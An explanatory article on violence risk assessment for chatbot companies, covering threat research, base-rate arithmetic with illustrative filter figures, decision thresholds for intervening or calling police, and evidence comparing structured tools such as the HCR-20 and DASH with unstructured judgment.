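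Neither a threat's plausibility nor expressed urgency, such as a deadline, was linked to whether the person approached the target. This finding matters for a company such as OpenAI, which notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk. The finding doesn't make that threshold wrong, because a realistic threat for tomorrow leaves less time to check than a vague one. But a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a user just because the threat sounds far-fetched or has no date attached.

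James and colleagues also sorted threats by their immediate purpose. Twenty-seven people had threatened mainly to shock or hurt the recipient, and only two of them approached. Threats meant to force someone to do something were linked to approach among people with a grievance. The tenant's message fits neither description, because his landlord will never read it. It looks more like what the researchers call screaming, a threat that relieves the feelings of the person who makes it. They had only three such cases, too few to analyse, so the study provides almost no evidence about the kind of threat that chatbots may receive most often.

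Persistence was a more consistent sign of an approach than tone. In the royal family study, 79% of the people who communicated and then approached had made contact more than once, compared with 49% of those who only communicated. Three factors together (grandiosity, repeated communication and using more than one means of communication) gave an AUC of 0.82. Among people who wrote to celebrities, desperation in the first letter roughly doubled the odds of an approach, and desperation in the last letter before the approach raised them by as much as four times.

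Desperation could appear in a chat in much the same way. Repeated contact is harder to apply to chatbots. It was a warning sign when people kept writing to a stranger who did not want to hear from them, but talking to a chatbot every day is normal use.

### Threats as a reason to inquire

Dietz and Martell wanted people to report and assess threats, along with strange letters and visits that involved no threat. Some specialists nevertheless took the early studies to mean that threats were unimportant. Meloy, who later built the TRAP-18, wrote in 2000 that "Threats are not that big a deal", but he has since described that view as a misunderstanding.

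A threat is still a reason to ask questions, even if most threats lead to nothing. For the tenant, that would include finding out whether he has been drinking and when he has to leave the flat.

Warren and colleagues argue that clinicians should respond to a threat with more treatment, rather than simply rejecting the patient or relying on legal sanctions. Many people who make threats will never harm anyone else, but they may harm themselves. Of the 613 people in Victoria, 19 committed a homicide and 16 killed themselves, so anyone who asks the tenant about his landlord should also ask whether he is thinking of suicide.

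## The arithmetic of rare events

The FBI found leakage in 56% of the active shooters it studied. A reviewer who also knows how common attacks and leakage are can use Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, to calculate the chance that a person who leaks will attack.

P(attack | leak) = P(leak | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(leak)

Imagine a city with a million adults, ten of whom will attack someone in the coming year. Suppose that 56% of the attackers say something alarming beforehand, and that 1% of the other adults say something equally alarming. The 56% comes from research, and the other numbers are invented. Five or six attackers will make alarming statements, but so will about 10,000 people who don't attack anyone. About 1 in 1,800 of the people who make such statements will be an attacker.

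Leakage is still strong evidence in this city, because it raises the chance of an attack 56-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,800. The 56 is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of attackers who show a sign (56%) divided by the share of everyone else who does (1%). Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For leakage to make an attack as likely as not, the ratio would have to be about 100,000, which means only five or six harmless people in the whole city could ever talk that way.

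The weakness in the calculation is the 1%, which nobody has measured. If only 0.1% of harmless people said such things, the chance would rise to about 1 in 180.

### Positive predictive value

The same reasoning works for any test. In a population of N people, the test correctly flags N × base rate × sensitivity. It wrongly flags N × (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). Positive predictive value is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

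PPV = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The formula gives roughly the PPV that studies have found. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) reported a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 36% for violence tools, in groups where typically 32% of people were later violent. The formula gives a PPV of 40% for those figures, and the median PPV in the studies was 41%. If only 1% of people had been violent, and the tools had the same sensitivity and specificity, 1.4% of the people they flagged would have been violent.

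A much better test also produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare enough. Education Next (2023) repeats an example from Vox in which a school system gives a 99% accurate test to 100,000 people, one of whom is a future shooter. The test wrongly flags about 1,000 of the others. The table shows how a filter with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity performs as the base rate falls.

| Base rate | Share of flagged people who are true cases |
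|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |

A company could describe this filter as 99.9% accurate in every row. A filter that flagged nobody would be even more accurate in the last row, at 99.99999%, but it would miss every attacker. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who are harmless, is equally uninformative. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, a study of suicide prediction, leaves it out because it is nearly 100% wherever the researchers set the cut-off.

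### An illustrative platform with a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. The company uses three stages like OpenAI's: a software filter, reviewers and investigators. All the figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Sensitivity and specificity | Planners left | Others left | Chance that a remaining user is a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | – | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
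| Software filter | 95%, 99.9% | 95 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Reviewers | 90%, 99% | 86 | 10,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Investigators | 90%, 98% | 77 | 200 | 28% |

The software flags nearly all the planners, along with a million other people. The later stages rule out nearly all of those other people, so that roughly one remaining user in four is planning an attack, compared with 1 in 10 million at the start. But the process misses 23 of the 100 planners, most of whom the software had flagged and a later stage wrongly ruled out.

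The share of true cases among the people left at the end depends heavily on the inputs. It would be 79% with 1,000 planners among the billion users, but under 4% with ten. Lowering the software's specificity from 99.9% to 99% reduces that share as much as having ten planners instead of 100, because it multiplies the false alarms by ten. A company that wants to know what share of its flags are correct therefore has to measure specificity to several decimal places, and test sets of a few thousand conversations are too small for that.

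The reviewers' job would also be miserable. Someone who read 100 flagged conversations a day would find a planner about once every five months of work, and clearing the million flags would take 10,000 working days. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A tired reviewer who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss the real one, so 90% is probably too high an estimate of sensitivity.

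### Stages that share their errors

The calculation assumes that the stages make independent errors. Reviewers must be as good at clearing harmless users the software flagged as they would be at clearing other harmless users. The planners the software flags must also be no easier for reviewers to recognise than the planners it misses.

Neither is likely when every stage uses the same transcript. The software will flag a novelist who spends weeks working out how her character would poison a colleague, and the reviewer may be concerned for the same reasons. The harmless users who reach the reviewers are the ones who look most like planners. Suppose the reviewers clear only 90% of them, instead of 99%, and the investigators clear only 80%. Then 20,000 harmless users remain after both stages, rather than 200. Even if the reviewers and investigators kept all 95 planners, only about 1 in 210 of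 the remaining users would be planning an attack.

Shared errors can help the three stages catch planners who announce their plans, since every stage will detect the announcement, but not a planner who asks only polite questions, because the software never passes her case to anyone.

OpenAI's reviewers have more to go on than a filter that reads one message at a time, but most of it is still text the user typed. Evidence from another source does more to make the errors independent. Whether the tenant has bought petrol doesn't depend on how frightening his message sounded, so a neighbour or a shop receipt can clear or incriminate him in a way that a third reading of the message can't. A user's answer to a chatbot's question falls between rereading and outside evidence, because it is new information but comes from the same person.

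A company can at least measure the problem. It should test its reviewers on conversations the software has already flagged, and its investigators on cases the reviewers have referred to them. Testing each stage on ordinary conversations will make the process look far better than it is.

### When to act

Whether a 1 in 10,500 chance or a 28% chance is high enough depends on what the company proposes to do about it. Let p be the chance that the user will attack, H the harm an attack would do, e the chance that the action prevents it, and C the cost of the action, including any harm to an innocent user. If the company does nothing, the expected harm is p × H. If it acts, the expected harm is p × (1 − e) × H, plus the cost C. Acting is better when:

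p × H × e > C

Put another way, the company should act once p exceeds C ÷ (H × e).

This threshold can vary widely with the response. Suppose, again with invented values, that an attack does one million units of harm, and that asking a user what is going on, or offering help, does one unit of harm by annoying them and prevents 2% of attacks. Suppose also that a police visit prevents half of attacks but does 20,000 units of harm, because it frightens people and can end in an arrest or worse. The question or offer is then worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 1 in 20,000, and the police visit only if it is above 1 in 25.

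In the platform example, the chatbot should therefore put its question to everyone the software flags. Sending police to the same million people would do about 400 times more harm than good. Police visits would still be unjustified after the reviewers' stage, when the figure is 1 in 120, but would be worthwhile after the investigators' stage, when it is 28%. If the stages share their errors as described above, the final figure falls to about 1 in 210 and the visits are no longer worthwhile. Whether to call the police can thus depend on an assumption about errors that a company may never have tested.

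The company needs to do some filtering before it asks even the question, because asking all one billion users whether they were planning an attack would do a billion units of harm and prevent about two million. When more than one action passes the test, the company should choose the one with the largest net benefit. At 28%, that is the police visit by a wide margin.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning in reverse to work out how someone weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must regard a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, since the odds at 20% are one to four. By the same calculation, a company that calls the police at 4% treats a missed chance to intervene as 24 times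 worse than a needless visit. OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk doesn't state a probability, so nobody outside the company can work out how it weighs the two errors.

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) describes an economic study of American primary care that calculated how accurate a suicide prediction model must be to justify its cost. For safety planning and telephone calls, the model was accurate enough if 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide, or 0.07% would die by it. The thresholds for cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more resources, were 1.7% and 0.2%. So a telephone call can be worth making even if more than 99 of every 100 people who receive it would not have attempted suicide.

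An offer of help may also benefit people the test has wrongly flagged. The tenant may have no intention of burning anything but still need advice about his eviction. If he is glad of the advice, C is close to zero or even negative, so the company hardly needs to know the probability of an attack. A police visit, however, is rarely welcome. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. Those 54 days are part of C if the lawyer is right, but the arrest may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true.

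The companies already vary the severity of their responses to some extent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) lists calming the user down, withholding harmful details and suggesting safer alternatives. Each burdens an honest user much less than a ban or a referral. Withholding details can still deprive that user of something useful, though, and it prevents little if someone planning harm can find the same details elsewhere in a minute.

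The rule has two weaknesses. First, nobody knows e for a chatbot's question, and it could be negative, since Fein and colleagues warned that an interview can push a desperate person to act sooner. If it is negative, asking would be wrong however small the burden. Second, H is easy to inflate. The woman's questions concern an office full of people, which is a good reason to follow them up at a lower probability than the tenant's threat to one man. But a company could use the same reasoning to justify almost any intrusion on almost any user by imagining a large enough massacre.

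Successful intervention also makes it harder to measure how accurate the flags are. Singh (2013) counts a high-risk rating as correct only if the person goes on to commit an antisocial act. By that standard, a high-risk rating is a false alarm if the police talk the person out of a planned attack. A company that acts on its flags will therefore tend to underestimate their accuracy unless it also looks for evidence of planning.

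### How common sensitive conversations are

Companies have published very few figures that could replace the invented ones. The best known are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) still cited them in November 2026.

| Type of conversation | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
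|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, because one person can show signs of more than one. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used ChatGPT's user count at the time, more than 800 million a week, to convert the percentages into 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal plans and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

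These are estimates of how many conversations look worrying, and they too can include false positives. If OpenAI had counted suicidal users with a classifier of 99.9% specificity and not corrected for false positives, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million could have been errors. OpenAI says that such conversations are hard to detect, that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, and that its estimates may change materially. It also acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

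There seems to be no comparable published figure for violence. In a 2026 project, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to handle conversations about suicide and about harming others, but it said only that the cases needing caution were "much rarer" than safe ones. It has since announced more than 200 police referrals for the third quarter of 2026, without saying how many users or conversations they came from. According to Rijo, OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, and the company hasn't said which measurements it will include.

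A percentage for violent conversations would be useful, but it would give only P(leak), the denominator in Bayes' rule, for chatbot users. To estimate the danger posed by one user, a company would also need to know how many of its users go on to attack someone, and how many of those attackers had said anything alarming to the chatbot.

### Whether low base rates make assessment pointless

Some clinicians would conclude that risk assessment is futile. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that up to 99.8% of patients rated as high risk will not die by suicide in the near future, while nearly half of those who do had been rated low risk. Guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using the assessments for prediction. Mossman similarly argues that even reasonably accurate instruments may have little practical value for clinicians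 who make decisions about violent patients. Attacks by chatbot users are presumably much rarer than suicides among psychiatric patients, so the objection should apply even more strongly to them.

Most people flagged as at risk of a rare event will not experience it. That is a good objection to locking people up or sending police to their homes because of a score, but a much weaker objection to cheap and helpful responses. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* tested a model on patients who had just left hospital. The 5% with the highest predicted risk included 41% of those who died by suicide within seven days. Only about 1 in 500 of that group died in that week, so detaining all of them would have been indefensible. But a hospital with enough staff to call one patient in twenty could use the model to reach about eight times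 as many of the patients who would die that week as it would by choosing at random.

A high share of deaths among people rated low also doesn't show that the ratings were poor. Peart and colleagues cite a British analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. The quality of those judgments depends on what share of all patients received the same rating. If it was 98%, the 2% rated higher accounted for 12% of the deaths, six times their share. The 88% figure is still a good reason not to refuse someone help because of a low rating.

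Base rates also depend on the group being assessed and the outcome being predicted. Among the people in Victoria convicted of threatening to kill, 44% were later convicted of violence and 3% committed a homicide. An assessor who put the chance of violence at one in ten million in every case would have been badly wrong. A chatbot company that scans all its users faces a much lower base rate than an assessor whose cases have already caused concern.

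Seyedsalehi and Fazel want suicide risk tools to estimate a probability instead of sorting people into high and low risk. This would suit graded responses, since asking a user a question is justified at a much lower probability than sending the police. But the estimates have to be accurate, so that about 1% of the people given a 1% chance of suicide die by suicide. Suicide researchers can check this against thousands of deaths. Nobody has data on nearly that many attacks by chatbot users, so a company that told the police a user had a 5% chance of attacking someone would have little basis for choosing 5% over 0.5%. In the example above, the police visit is worthwhile only at the higher figure.

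## Comparisons of structured and unstructured judgment

A reviewer choosing between an estimate of 5% and one of 0.5% can go by an overall impression of the conversation or work through a fixed set of factors. Psychologists have compared these approaches since the 1950s, mostly by checking predictions about prisoners and psychiatric patients against what those people later did. Structured methods usually do better, though often by less than their supporters claim.

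### The debate since Meehl

The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that there are only two ways to combine facts about a person. One is mechanical, such as an equation or a table, and the other is informal, in the clinician's head. He reviewed 20 studies that had compared them. In all but one, the mechanical method did about as well as the clinician or better, according to Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*

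Early reviews of predictions of violence were even harsher. In 1974, Ennis and Litwack compared psychiatrists' testimony on dangerousness to flipping coins. Monahan, who reviewed the five studies available in 1981, estimated that clinicians were right at most a third of the time. In 1983, the American Psychiatric Association told the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists should not testify about long-term dangerousness, but the court disagreed. Since courts kept asking for predictions, researchers turned to improving them, and by 2010 they had developed more than 400 tools.

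A clinician who is right about a third of the people he calls dangerous is still doing far better than chance if only 5% of the group will be violent. In 1994, Mossman reanalysed the older studies using AUC, which doesn't depend on how common violence is, and found that clinicians were modestly better than chance.

Two large meta-analyses estimated how much more accurate statistical prediction is than clinical judgment. Grove and colleagues (2000) found an advantage of about 10% across 136 studies. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found an advantage of 13% across 67 studies, and of 17% for violent or criminal behaviour. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal* gives both sets of figures. But these meta-analyses covered all kinds of clinical judgment, including career advice. Each included ten or fewer studies of offending, and those studies tested formulas made for research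 rather than tools used in practice.

The same meta-analyses found that the gap widened when clinicians had only an interview to go on and narrowed when they knew the base rate. A chatbot is in much the same position as a clinician with only an interview. The base rate is easier to supply, at least to reviewers. A company could tell them what share of past flags led to evidence of a planned attack, so they don't start each case overestimating the danger.

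### Problems with the older studies

Viljoen and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier reviews and found nine that compared structured and unstructured judgments of offending. All six that discussed the comparison in their conclusions favoured structured judgment. Viljoen and colleagues then examined the 46 original studies of unstructured judgment, covering 11,174 people, that those reviews drew on. They rated 41 of the studies (89%) as having a high risk of bias. About two-thirds of the 46 dated from the 1980s or earlier.

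Many of the studies had not measured anyone's opinion about risk. In 19 of them, researchers inferred that opinion from a legal decision, for example by treating a recommendation for release as a prediction that the person was safe. But a judge may release someone because the offence was minor or the jail is full. Inferring opinions this way is like assuming that OpenAI's reviewers consider a user harmless whenever the company doesn't report that user to police.

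The comparison was also unfair to the clinicians in some ways. Researchers made the structured ratings only for the study, while most of the unstructured judgments came from professionals doing their ordinary work, who may have prevented some of the violence they predicted. Researchers had also tested most of the statistical models on the same people they had used to build them, which inflates accuracy. Mossman found an AUC of 0.89 for such models on their original samples but 0.71 on new ones.

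More recent studies disagree about whether ordinary people can predict reoffending as accurately as risk tools. In 2018, Dressel and Farid asked people recruited online to predict whether real defendants would reoffend, using short descriptions. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but they were told after each of their 50 predictions whether it was right. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 without feedback, the tools did significantly better than the participants. People who review flagged chats are more like the participants in the second study, because they will rarely learn what happened to a user whose flag was dismissed.

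Viljoen and colleagues concluded that the evidence for tools did not meet current medical standards. They still expected better studies to favour tools, and then set out to test that expectation.

### Direct comparisons

The best current evidence is the meta-analysis that followed, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025). They registered their plan in advance and included only studies that directly compared tools with unstructured judgments. The 31 studies they found contained 169 effect sizes (separate measurements of accuracy) from 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did.

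The advantage of structured judgment remained when the researchers accounted for risk of bias, so weak studies are unlikely to explain it. It also held across different populations, settings and outcome measures, which makes it more likely that structure would help in a new setting. However, these findings don't show how much it would help someone reading chat transcripts.

A significant difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small. The 2021 review covered three meta-analyses of violent offending, and in two of them unstructured judgment had an AUC between about 0.56 and 0.64. The main tools for predicting violence have AUCs of around 0.7. An assessor with an AUC of 0.6 would rank the more dangerous of two people higher in 60 out of 100 pairs, and a tool with an AUC of 0.7 would do so in 70. These figures come from different groups of people, so the true gap could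 be larger or smaller.

### The accuracy of the tools

A tool can be more accurate than unstructured judgment and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. The violence tools that Fazel and colleagues reviewed had a median positive predictive value of 41%. Their median negative predictive value was 91%, so about nine in ten of the people rated low risk were not later violent.

The second figure is more impressive, but it also depends on the base rate, which was typically 32%. With the sensitivity and specificity Fazel and colleagues reported, the tools would rate nearly three-quarters of people as moderate or high risk. Those people would have about a 40% chance of violence, only slightly above the base rate, while people rated low risk would have about a 9% chance. The tools are therefore better at identifying a fairly safe minority than at identifying dangerous people. That could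 help a hospital decide whom to release first, but it would do little for a chatbot company, because nearly all of its users are already harmless.

The results vary with the kind of offence. The National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* reports that 23% of the people rated as moderate or high risk by tools for sexual offending went on to offend sexually. Among people given those ratings by tools that predict any offence, 52% went on to offend. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

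Critics see less progress than the field claims. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* argues that it is too simple to say modern tools predict better than clinicians. The old clinical opinions lost credibility because they produced too many false positives. If about two in three people called dangerous were harmless then, and about three in five are now, the improvement looks small. But those figures come from groups with different base rates, so comparing them can't show whether the methods improved. The 2025 meta-analysis compares the methods directly, so it is better evidence, and it favours tools.

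*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. For tools with enough independent tests, it pools the AUCs for later violent offending.

| Tool | Pooled AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Historical items of the HCR-20 alone | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
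| HCR-20, version 2 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99, a tool for sexual offenders | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The historical items alone did at least as well as the whole HCR-20, which also covers the patient's present state and future circumstances. The difference could easily be chance, but this comparison gives no sign that the extra items improved prediction. A chatbot usually has information about a user's present state rather than their history. The tenant's messages, for example, show his mood tonight but not whether he has ever hit anyone.

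Ogonah and colleagues judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because only one study checked calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates of violence. Most studies also counted only crimes that came to official attention, so a man who beat his wife without anyone reporting it would count as non-violent.

Palo Alto University cites a 2013 analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel, which found that studies by an assessment tool's designers reported accuracy about twice as high as independent studies did. No one disclosed a conflict of interest in any of the 25 studies that a designer helped write. A company that publishes accuracy figures for its own violence filter has a similar conflict, so outsiders should ask for an independent test.

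### Actuarial tools and structured professional judgment

The two kinds of structured method, structured professional judgment and actuarial tools, predict violence about equally well. Ogonah and colleagues found the same pooled AUC for the HCR-20, which uses structured professional judgment, and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which is actuarial. Palo Alto University describes two larger comparisons with similar results, including a review by Fazel and colleagues in which the type of tool made no significant difference to accuracy. However, a 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that actuarial tools outperformed unstructured judgment by a wider margin than structured professional judgment did, though few of its studies had compared the two structured methods directly.

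Researchers often test a structured professional judgment tool by adding up its item ratings, which turns it into something like an actuarial tool. In practice, the assessor gives a final rating that can depart from the total. Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies suggests that this step doesn't reduce accuracy, because structured professional judgment did particularly well when researchers used the final ratings.

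If accuracy is about the same, the choice depends on what an assessor needs. A formulation can guide a plan to help the tenant, which a score alone can't, but an assessor's bias or fatigue is less likely to distort the result of an actuarial rule.

Chatbot companies currently have too little outcome data to set the weight of each factor in an actuarial rule. A company could still write a fixed rule, such as always sending a case to an investigator if it involves a named target and a weapon. But the weights in that rule would be somebody's opinion, even though the rule would look mechanical.

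### The DASH form in British policing

Studies of the DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence) form show that structure doesn't always help. British police have used it since 2009. An officer called to an incident asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether she is very frightened, whether she has tried to separate in the past year and whether the abuser constantly calls or follows her. The officer records each answer as yes, no or not known. In many forces the same officer then grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. One set of guidance suggests a high grade for 14 or more yes answers but leaves the decision to professional judgment.

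*Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) tested the form on the records of one large metropolitan police force. In 41,570 incidents between current or former partners, 5.6% of victims suffered serious harm within a year, meaning an assault with injury or a more serious violent or sexual crime. The officers' grades predicted serious harm little better than chance, and each of the form's 27 questions was a weak predictor at best.

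The officers may have weighed the answers badly, or the answers may have contained little useful information. To find out, Turner and colleagues used a statistical model to weigh the same answers. It did only modestly better than the officers, so most of the problem was in the answers. The researchers attributed this to the difficulties of encounters between police and victims. An officer may be asking about stalking and suicidal thoughts at two in the morning with the abuser in the next room, and a woman who is afraid of him has good reason to say that everything is fine.

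A later paper supports this explanation. In *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022) built a model to predict domestic abuse and found that the DASH answers added almost nothing to it. The model was still more accurate than the officers' grades for every ethnic and socioeconomic group they examined. This weakens the case for assessing danger by asking chatbot users a list of questions, since the woman planning a visit to the county office has as much reason to give a reassuring answer as the frightened victim does.

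Inconsistent use is another likely reason. In some forces the attending officer grades the case, while in others a specialist does it later. Research in Practice, a British organisation that summarises research for social care, raises the concern that leaving the grading to a specialist separates the victim from the person who makes the final decision. OpenAI's reviewers are separated from the user in the same way.

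After a high grade, local agencies meet to plan the victim's protection, which may prevent the predicted harm. This probably explains some of the form's poor results, but it can't explain all of them. Officers graded only 3.7% of the partner incidents as high risk, while 5.6% of the victims suffered serious harm, so at least a third of the harmed victims had received a lower grade.

Richards (2009), who created the form, offers a different defence in *Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour Based Violence*, stating that risk assessment "is not a predictive process". A form can be useful without predicting anything, for instance by prompting an officer to ask about children in the house. But police also use the grades to decide which victims get the most help, which makes sense only if victims with high grades are in more danger than the others.

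*The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) risk assessment* (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results. Using data on about 25,000 incidents, it found that high grades were about five times as common before deadly violence as in cases with no further abuse. The AUC for deadly violence was 0.67, close to the figures for the psychiatric tools. The result may be better partly because the study compared the worst cases with those where nothing more happened. Police also have to sort all the cases in between, which is harder.

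Caulfield and colleagues agree that many of the questions don't predict anything, and argue that these add noise. When they removed those questions, the AUC for deadly violence rose to 0.80. A form trimmed to fit one set of cases will usually do worse on the next set, so another police force should check that figure before relying on it. The result is still a useful warning to a company that keeps adding signs to its list of concerns, because every useless item gives reviewers another reason to worry about someone harmless.

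Other police tools have the same problem as DASH. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage for health and crime outcomes* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the evidence does not support routine police use of most existing tools, although some newer ones based on large datasets do better.

### Missing information

An assessor often can't answer the questions on the list. In the DASH data, 19% of the incidents that remained after other exclusions had "not known" for all 27 questions, and Turner and colleagues had to leave them out of their model. Researchers commonly drop such answers or count them as "no". Counting them as "no" is risky because it treats missing information as evidence of safety.

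*"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk* (Laake, Roaldset and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "don't know" and "no" mean the same thing in practice. The study covered 517 young people in four psychiatric units and four residential care institutions. On admission, staff filled in the 12-item V-RISK-Y checklist, choosing "don't know" when they lacked the information to rate an item. They then recorded violence and threats involving 59 of the young people during their stays.

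Staff often answered "don't know", giving that answer for 43% of the young people on the severe trauma item and for 31% on the lack of empathy item. The table shows how often violence or threats followed each answer for four of the items.

| Item | Violence or threats after "no" | Violence or threats after "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of empathy | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| Poor insight | 4.8% | 16.0% |
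| Unrealistic planning | 7.3% | 13.8% |
| Previous violence | 4.9% | 3.8% |

For all of the 12 items except previous violence, "don't know" preceded violence more often than "no" did. Part of the pattern is due to who received the answers, because boys were more often violent than girls and the two types of institution also differed. Once Laake and colleagues controlled for sex and institution, only the result for lack of empathy remained significant. With 12 items tested, one significant result could well be due to chance. The study is a good reason not to count "don't know" as "no", but weak evidence that "don't know" is itself a danger sign.

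Applying even the stronger reading to chatbots would be a mistake. The staff had met these young people, and a boy who wouldn't talk or was too agitated to interview may have been more dangerous for that reason. A chatbot lacks most facts about nearly all its users because they came to ask about something else. If every unknown counted towards risk, a student asking for help with algebra would score higher than a user who had described his life in detail.

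A reviewer could record that the tenant has made a threat and that his access to petrol and history of violence are unknown. An investigator who read the file later could then see what to ask, whereas if the reviewer had written "no" for both unknowns, the investigator might assume that someone had checked.

### What structure can and can't do

Researchers don't know exactly why structured methods do better. Viljoen and colleagues (2021) suggest that tools may direct assessors to the right facts, help them give each fact the right weight, or stop them from clinging to a first impression. They add that nobody has tested these explanations adequately.

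The first and third are easy to see in the two invented cases. A reviewer who opens the tenant's conversation will notice the capitals and the talk of fire, and may then read everything else as confirmation. The woman makes no strong impression, so the reviewer may close her case within a minute. A list covering the target, the means, the timing and any research into security makes the reviewer look for the same things in both conversations. The reviewer could then see that nearly all the woman's questions are about preparation, which the tenant hasn't mentioned.

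A list also helps to keep irrelevant facts out. In *PROTOCOL*, a plan for a review of tools that assess violent extremism, Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2022) say a main fault of unstructured judgment is that assessors use irrelevant factors and neglect important ones. Without a list, a reviewer might be swayed by a user's religion or bad spelling without noticing.

Structure also makes judgments easier to compare. If two reviewers disagree about the tenant after rating the same items, their manager can see whether they differ over his intention or his access to the landlord. If each has written only "high" or "low", the manager can't see why they disagree. A company could also check years later which item ratings had been useful.

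But filling in a form doesn't remove an assessor's bias. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* explains that evaluators may depart from the risk score, and that moral disapproval of an offender can influence them more than the factors linked to reoffending. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, found that presenting case information in a set sequence did not protect criminal risk assessments against bias from context.

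Items in structured tools can be biased. Viljoen and colleagues point out that some tools count previous arrests several times, even though police arrest Black and Indigenous people more readily than others. Unstructured judgment can also be biased, and some studies show professionals assuming that Black youths are more dangerous than white ones. A list at least lets an outsider see which items cause the problem and ask for their removal.

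Structure also can't supply facts the assessor doesn't have, as the DASH studies show. A careful form applied to a short or dishonest conversation may even do harm if it makes a guess look like a finding. Whether using a tool reduces violence is a separate question, because even an accurate rating doesn't prevent violence unless someone acts on it.

### Rare attacks by strangers

Most of this evidence concerns people whom the courts, the police or hospitals already knew, and the outcome is usually another offence of a fairly common kind. An attack on strangers by someone with no record is far rarer, the attacker may never have met an assessor, and the factors that predict a bar fight may do little to predict an attack planned over months.

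Tools for violent extremism come closest to filling the gap, but there is little evidence behind them. Hassan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that all the tools then in practical use, including the TRAP-18, relied on structured professional judgment. A 2016 review found no study that tested whether any such tool predicted violence. This is partly because so few extremists reoffend that researchers can hardly measure accuracy, and partly because developers drew the tools' items from studies of attackers, often without a comparison group.

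Some evidence suggests that knowledge about ordinary violence also applies to radicalisation. Hassan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues in which psychological and personality factors familiar from general violence assessment explained more about radicalisation than social and demographic characteristics did. The existing research is therefore a reasonable source of items for a new list, but this finding doesn't show how accurate the list would be.

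The research therefore fits the tenant better than the woman. He is angry with a man he knows, and if he has a history of violence, an assessor can compare him with thousands of people in similar studies. The woman is a polite stranger asking about doors and guards. An assessor can use the structure of these methods to evaluate her, but there is hardly any evidence that the ratings would distinguish her from a novelist asking the same questions.

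## Trials and field evaluations of structured practice

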